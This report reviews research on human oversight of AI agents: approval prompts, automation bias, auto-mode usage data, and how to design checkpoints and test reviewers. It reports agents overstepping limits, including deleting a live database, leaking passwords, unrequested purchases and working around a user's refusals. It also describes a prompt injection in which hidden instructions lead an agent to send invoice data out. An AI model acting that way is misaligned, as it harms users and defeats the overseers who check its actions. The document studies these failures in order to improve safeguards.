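About five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start of the session, so fatigue from the session can't explain why they did. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their daily work, or trusted that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

### What the usage records add

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, that reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The testers' results are much stronger evidence of reflexive clicking.

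Claude Code also sometimes presents plans for approval, and users reject 39% of them, so they are clearly willing to read and refuse some requests. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, which is how Edwards and colleagues recommended phrasing security decisions. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different one, so the 39% doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger in plans.

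Many users had chosen to remove the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules allowed any command run through Python, which covers practically everything. For these users, the classifier replaces very little human checking, so it can hardly make them less vigilant.

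Removing prompts without replacing them has caused harm. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting a home directory or leaking a password. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear; a few involved both. Public reports mostly cover failures, so these counts illustrate how review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

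Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

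These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who had already chosen auto mode may have been more experienced or had safer work to do. The rates also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and ten sessions in each caused serious harm. If the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally dangerous.

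### A game with many more threats

Players of a public browser game, who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, did much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them.

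Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that read files outside the task, such as stored passwords. The command players missed most had a routine name, and 65% approved it even though the log just above the prompt showed it sending data to an outside server. Players seem to have judged commands largely by appearance.

That also led to false alarms. In 45% of cases, players blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one harmless command in five. Another 7% approved everything.

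The difference in prevalence could account for much of the gap between 66% and 13.6%. Signal detection theory predicts that an ideal observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who catches 66% of threats when they make up 34% of commands would catch about 12% if threats fell to 2% and nothing else changed. Real people shifted less than an ideal observer would in the checkpoint experiments, so rarity is probably only part of the explanation. The players also knew they were looking for attacks, and the commands were different.

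Time pressure should have had the opposite effect and made the players miss more. Their miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a run. Wauters sees signs of fatigue in the rise but notes that players may have rushed as the clock ran out. Players made about ten decisions per run, so they had little time to get tired.

### Do people stay alert without prompts?

Anthropic's experiment shows that people approve dangerous commands and suggests that prompts tire them. It doesn't measure their attention after the prompts are removed. A developer in auto mode can still watch the agent work, stop it and read the finished code. To find out whether months of auto mode make people worse at this, researchers would have to compare how developers with and without auto mode handle the same harmful action, one that the classifier lets through.

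The closest field evidence is fairly encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

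Some of that increase may be corrections that would otherwise have been made at the approval prompt, since a person who approves every action can refuse a bad one there and has less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of new users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Users were checking whether the work was going well, which is different from watching for dangerous actions.

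*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested what happens when software removes only some of the prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and other errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary. The other seven were what Yan calls overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

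One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a model let eight necessary actions through, and the participants approved or refused the other ten. A third group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model filtered first | Wrote their own rules |
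|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The model's filtering raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%. According to signal detection theory, this should have made people more willing to refuse, but they approved slightly more of the overreach. That increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the expected improvement. People spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, though the model may have removed the prompts that were quickest to decide.

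This is a reason not to assume that people will give the remaining prompts the attention they save when others are removed. It is not a strong reason, because a day of 18 actions gives people little time to tire of prompts or to notice that the mix has changed. Overreach is also partly a matter of opinion. More than 80% of people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would consider helpful.

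### Rules that put off the decision

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, in response to prompts. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

The private-information rule is the most revealing. The assistant didn't need to read any private information that day, so "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions without interfering with its work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would try to read when they wrote the rule.

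"Ask" postpones the decision until the action is in front of the person and looks useful, so it can be less cautious than it sounds. Writing the rules might also have made people feel protected and therefore less careful, an effect called risk compensation. The ratings don't support this explanation, because all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between them.

The 67% approval rate is hard to interpret because people who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people more open to approving them. The total share of overreach blocked avoids this problem. After adjustment, it was 20 percentage points lower in the rule-writing group than in the group asked to approve every action. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was 25 points without them. The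 gap between the rule-writing and model-filtered groups was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What developers say about their approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

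People who volunteer for such a survey may have unusually strong views, but their answers are a useful guide to which requests people check most carefully. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible, but it leaves routine-looking requests with the least scrutiny, and the results of the approval game suggest that those requests need it most.

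When asked how they oversee an agent, 69% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected it when necessary, 52% checked the result at the end, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. They could choose more than one answer. Many also used the agent's displayed reasoning, but 42% sometimes skipped it or stopped reading early because of time, fatigue or too much information. With a three-hour deadline, one interviewee would test whether the program worked and ship it without reading anything.

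Even when a person carefully refuses a request, the agent may still do what they meant to prevent. Another interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Each prompt covers only one action, but the person refusing it may have been objecting to the whole approach.

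### When the agent states its view first

Approval prompts rely on the person being able to judge the agent's work independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether people can do this. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse invented data on whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

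The analysis described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure farms by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know that its view had been assigned.

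Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor who asked the analyst about such a decision would probably conclude that a person had made it.

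KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, so most participants did not abandon a considered opinion. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But among participants who had already taken a side when the agent argued for the other, 60% switched. Asking people for their own answer first might therefore not protect them here, just as it did not in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues.

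The 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible and following a good argument for one of them was often reasonable. The trial does not show whether analysts would have caught a mistake. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, which ordinary agents usually don't, but ordinary agents still have consistent preferences. Without an assigned view, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so a thousand analysts using it could all favor the same options without anyone noticing.

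The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less certain. A separate coin flip determined which recommendation the agent favoured, and the agent's preference shifted participants' choices by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been correct for 61%. A person who approves only the final recommendation may be approving a conclusion that earlier choices have largely determined.

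These were experienced users of the method but newcomers to the subject, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Expertise in the task may help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the results, so they finished less.

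An agent's advice can also make people more accurate. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees and explains its verdicts. Analysts who used it gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than a control group's, and they found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the product. Despite the average gain, analysts may have done worse on the emails the agent got wrong, as people did with wrong verdicts on faces.

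### Reading the code afterwards

If developers stop approving individual commands, reviewing the finished code becomes the main human check. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is added to the shared code. Salerno and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and others that pull requests co-written with AI went through faster than human-only ones and received fewer recorded comments and reviews. The AI-assisted changes might have been simpler, or reviewers might have looked at them less closely.

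Eye-tracking research cited in the same paper suggests that developers don't review code labelled as AI-written as carefully as they intend to. They looked at it for longer and read it differently, but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

The volume of code also matters. If a firm's developers start using agents and submit twice as many pull requests, and the firm later reverses the same share of them, the number of reversals also doubles.

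The steady share of reversed changes does not show that review kept up with the extra code. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so a change with an undiscovered flaw counts as a success. Because output doubled, a steady share also means that twice as many changes were reversed. To measure whether reviewers had become less vigilant, the firm would need to know how many faults were in the code they approved.

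## Designing human checkpoints for AI deployment

A human checkpoint is a point where a process waits for a person to inspect and approve before continuing. An AI system passes through several. Its developer signs off on test results, reviews code and approves the release, and its users then approve its actions and review its outputs. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so adding a person to a process does not by itself make it much safer.

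### Where a person is worth asking

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that sorts an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Rules block some actions outright and let low-risk ones through, and a person decides the rest.

An action needs a check more if it could do serious harm or can't be undone, but having a person do the check helps only if they know something the machine doesn't. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that users often do. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user cares about, and no model, however capable, can recover information that the user never gave it. But a developer looking at the command "python3 setup.py" has no such advantage. If that command could do serious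 harm, it is better to run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment where software can reach only certain files and services.

These considerations give different answers at different checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | What software can check silently | What needs a person | Can a mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sign-off | Whether every test ran and each score is within its limit | Whether the tests cover the dangers that matter, and what a strange result means | Yes, until release |
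| Code review | Whether the program passes its tests and contains no exposed passwords | Whether the firm wants the change, especially if it alters access rights or a safety check | Usually, but not once data has leaked |
| Release approval | Whether earlier steps are complete, and whether errors rise during a gradual launch | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Only while the developer controls every copy |
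| An agent's action | Whether it stays within set files, services and spending limits | Whether the user wants this payment, message or deletion | Depends on backups and on who receives it |
| Review of outputs | Whether totals add up and quoted sources exist | Whether the advice suits the person who will get it | Until someone acts on it |

A person's time is best spent on release approval, because releases are rare, a mistake can affect every user, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that others have downloaded. Reviewing individual agent actions is the least worthwhile use of a person's time, because there are so many of them and most are harmless and easy to reverse.

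### Fewer and weightier requests

Suppose an approval prompt takes 30 seconds of a developer's time, worth 50 cents, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. A developer who catches 14% of harmful actions stops one for every 7,100 prompts, at a cost of about $3,600. One who catches 60% stops one for every 1,700 prompts, at a cost of about $830. Prompts are worth their cost only when the average harmful action would do more damage than it costs to stop one. Most bad edits to a backed-up file would do far less damage than that, but wrongly deleting a customer database would do more.

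Cutting the number of requests saves time, but it may not lead people to judge the remaining ones better. It did not in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant.

The gate also has to sort actions correctly, and its rules tend to loosen. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that nothing later narrows it. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database, which they attribute to settings that let it write to live data during development work. Software cannot yet write these rules reliably. In one system they cite, a language model generated only 71% of the rules needed.

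A sensible checkpoint would let permissions expire, so that approval for one task does not carry over to the next. Users would see a few more prompts, but at a point when they have some reason to read them.

### Plans instead of steps

An agent can present its whole plan for approval before it starts, which replaces dozens of requests with one. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than they reject single actions.

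In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people find its faults. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third to do both, while a control group answered no questions.

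The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often and the group that considered changes accepted it most often, but no group differed significantly from the control group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people who answered no questions. Because these results conflict, the experiment gives little reason to add such questions. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, but those questions did not improve their judgement.

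Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent departs from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Software should compare each action with the approved plan and ask for approval again when they differ.

### Consequences instead of commands

Some harmful actions look innocent even to a careful reader. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to go through supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The request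 is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues built a display that shows the consequence of approving a request directly above the approval button, for example that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows. This information comes from a record of what the agent did rather than the agent's own account. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half of the requests were unsafe.

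| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

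People with the last display were better at telling safe from unsafe, not just more suspicious. A rough calculation from the table puts their sensitivity (d′) at about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for people who saw only the short description. Most of the improvement came from having the facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points fewer, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

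The extra information doubled the time per decision, so it suits a few important requests better than hundreds of small ones. To suggest why only some aids work, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A plain statement of where a file came from can meet that condition, but a long account of the agent's reasoning probably can't.

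In the experiment, every stated consequence was correct. In practice, software has to find the consequence first, and in a separate test the monitor behind the display detected 89% of 120 violations. If reviewers catch 76% of the violations it shows them and none of those it misses, the two together stop about 68%. The monitor would stop more if it blocked what it detected without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues used it that way with one agent, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly less of its legitimate work. A person is more useful where the user's instructions are unclear or the record is incomplete, because the monitor then has no clear result to act on.

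### An answer before the machine's

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the machine's can compare the two. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button, obstacles that researchers call cognitive forcing.

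Participants followed the AI's wrong ingredient suggestions 64% of the time when they appeared at once and 48% of the time when participants met an obstacle. The obstacles raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the obstacles recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Across all the meals, accuracy on this question was nearly the same with the obstacles (57%) as without them (56%), so people must have lost some accuracy on the meals the AI got right. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another, so answering first may be no better than a short wait.

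Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people gave their own answers first and still adopted many of the machine's errors.

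Even experienced reviewers need some protection from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Recording a radiologist's rating before showing the suggestion would at least make it possible to see afterwards what the suggestion had changed.

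It may be safer never to show reviewers the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw the model's answers did much better on the questions it got right and hardly any better on those it got wrong. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. Software can then combine their answers with the model's.

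This method takes more effort because a person has to do the same work as the machine. It suits reviewing medical images or fraud decisions better than approving an agent's commands, since a developer can hardly be expected to guess the next command before seeing it.

### Tired, interested and out of practice

Reviewers get tired, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. There is better evidence that attention declines than that rotation restores it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session, so rest alone would not have helped them much. With rotation, each new reviewer also has to work out what the agent has been doing, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before their shifts.

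A limit on how many items each person reviews is more basic. If a careful review takes three minutes, 200 items take ten hours. An organisation that gives one person 200 such items a day accepts, knowingly or not, that most won't get a careful review.

Employers could look for signs of tiredness in their own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether complex actions get no more time than simple ones. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software records time can leave the window open while away from the desk.

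Even a rested reviewer may have an incentive to approve. Someone supervising an agent usually wants its task finished, and a product team reviewing its own launch wants the launch to go ahead. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from approval and dropping targets that reward the volume of output. These changes should make it easier to refuse something that already looks doubtful. They are less likely to help people notice a problem, because Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, and adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's study.

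Independent reviewers know less about the work than the product team and need time to learn it. They have little independence if both they and the product team report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without the machine as a remedy for skill loss. If a machine doubles a person's output, one unaided day in every 20 reduces total output by about 2.5%. The benefit is uncertain because the evidence that experienced staff lose skill is inconsistent. But unaided days also let an employer see how well people do alone, which it otherwise has no way of knowing. New staff probably need many more of these days, since they may never have learned the task. Ordinary work is poor practice for rare failures, so staff should spend some of the time on realistic examples of them.

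### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A seeded test item is a known threat placed among real cases to measure and maintain a checker's catch rate, as airports do with false images of weapons. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries, and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the checker.

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 items a day and one in 1,000 is bad, so a bad item arrives about once every five working days. Adding four planted bad items a day increases the reviewer's workload by 2% and means that, on average, 4.2 of 204 items are bad, or about 2%.

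The seeds also make it possible to measure the catch rate in a reasonable time. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* seeds, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* near 50%, a margin of ten percentage points requires 96 seeds, or 24 working days. Collecting 96 real bad items would take 480 working days, and the organisation would still have to find out about the ones the reviewer missed.

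Managers should not read much into shorter periods. In a week of 20 seeds, a reviewer with a steady catch rate of 50% will usually catch from six to 14. Disciplining someone for a week with seven catches would mostly punish bad luck. Ten reviewers review 960 seeds in 24 days, enough to measure the team's average to within about three percentage points.

The catch rate measured with seeds may be much too high for reviewers who don't get them. An ideal observer with a sensitivity of 2 who catches half of the bad items when 2% of items are bad would catch only about 6% of them when one in 1,000 is bad. Real people adjust less, but an organisation can't run seeds for a month, record 50% and assume that the figure will hold after it stops. The same observer would also raise four or five false alarms a day with the seeds, which someone has to deal with, and almost none without them.

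Like airport officers, reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds instead of the threats. Suppose a reviewer identifies 40% of the seeds as tests because they look artificial, and catches 20% of the rest. The reviewer scores 52% on the seeds but catches only 20% of real threats. To limit this, the people who write seeds should base them on real incidents, vary their timing and retire those that have become familiar. They can also compare scores on new and old seeds. If reviewers do much better on the old ones, they have probably learned to recognise them.

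A seed that a reviewer approves must never take effect. This is fairly simple for an agent's command, because the software can display a dangerous command with an approval button that does nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment. Code is harder because a planted flaw sits in a real change, and approval normally adds that change to the product. A separate system must keep a list of the seeds and block them after approval, and the reviewer should not be able to see the list or turn off the block.

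At a catch rate of 50%, the reviewer approves two planted faults a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days. If the block that keeps them out of the live system fails for 1% of them, five go live. The reviewer would miss about 25 real faults in the same year, so the test would add a fifth to the harm it was meant to reduce. If blocking is that unreliable, it is safer to test reviewers on copies of the work that have no connection to the live system.

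Seeds work only where people review many items. A company that approves one release a month would need eight years to collect 96 results, even if every release were a test. For release decisions and evaluation sign-offs, occasional rehearsals and a later review of past decisions are more practical, though neither gives a precise catch rate.

### Supporting the overseer or replacing the approval

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise AI agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They therefore ask developers and employers to take the mental demands of oversight as seriously as the agent's abilities.

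Because developers train models partly on users' reactions, training could also create a feedback loop. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, agents could learn to produce more of them, and people would then check even less. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise as they happen. Others expect better-behaved models to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could reward the wrong behaviour.

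The alternative is to stop asking people about most actions. Anthropic has moved toward this by making a classifier the default in Claude Code. A sandbox can also replace most approvals. Huang and Zhou describe layers of containment that restrict an agent's files, network access and spending, and note that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, can run without approvals because its sandbox limits the damage. Tighter limits make the agent safer but less useful.

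Wang and colleagues oppose full automation. Of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a task and 16 let users limit what the agent could reach. None relied on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's intent. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies have found human participation more reliable. But these counts don't measure how many harmful actions each method stopped. Claude Code, one of the products, also changed its default four months later.

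Someone who hides instructions in a document to mislead an agent may also be able to mislead the model that guards the agent the same way. A fixed limit on files or spending doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't interpret the text.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what agents may do without approval, automatic checks before human review, and review of finished batches of work. The case for automation is stronger for single commands, because the classifier in Anthropic's test caught far more of the dangerous ones than people did. No comparable result supports Mitchell and colleagues' long list of remedies, some of which are new proposals.

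However, a sandbox would not have stopped the agent that sent invoice rows to the auditor, because it sent them through a permitted channel to a permitted recipient. Catching that transfer requires either software that tracks where the data came from or a person who remembers the instruction and can see what is in the file. If the user never said the rows were private, neither can help, so the agent has to ask before it sends them.

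### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

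When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is important because two people who look at the same verdict together may simply agree with it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

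Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two dates when the rules take effect: December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

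Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act requires the provider to make awareness of this bias possible. They doubt that this duty falls on the right party, because the organisation that uses the system controls the workload, incentives and working conditions that also cause the bias. That organisation must assign competent overseers under Article 26, but has no explicit duty to make them aware of automation bias.

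Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since training about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, and propose that the technical standards refer to current research on it.

Enforcement would be difficult in either case. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator has to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions about people nobody knows this for certain. Seeded test items would avoid this problem where an organisation can use them, because their right answers are known in advance.
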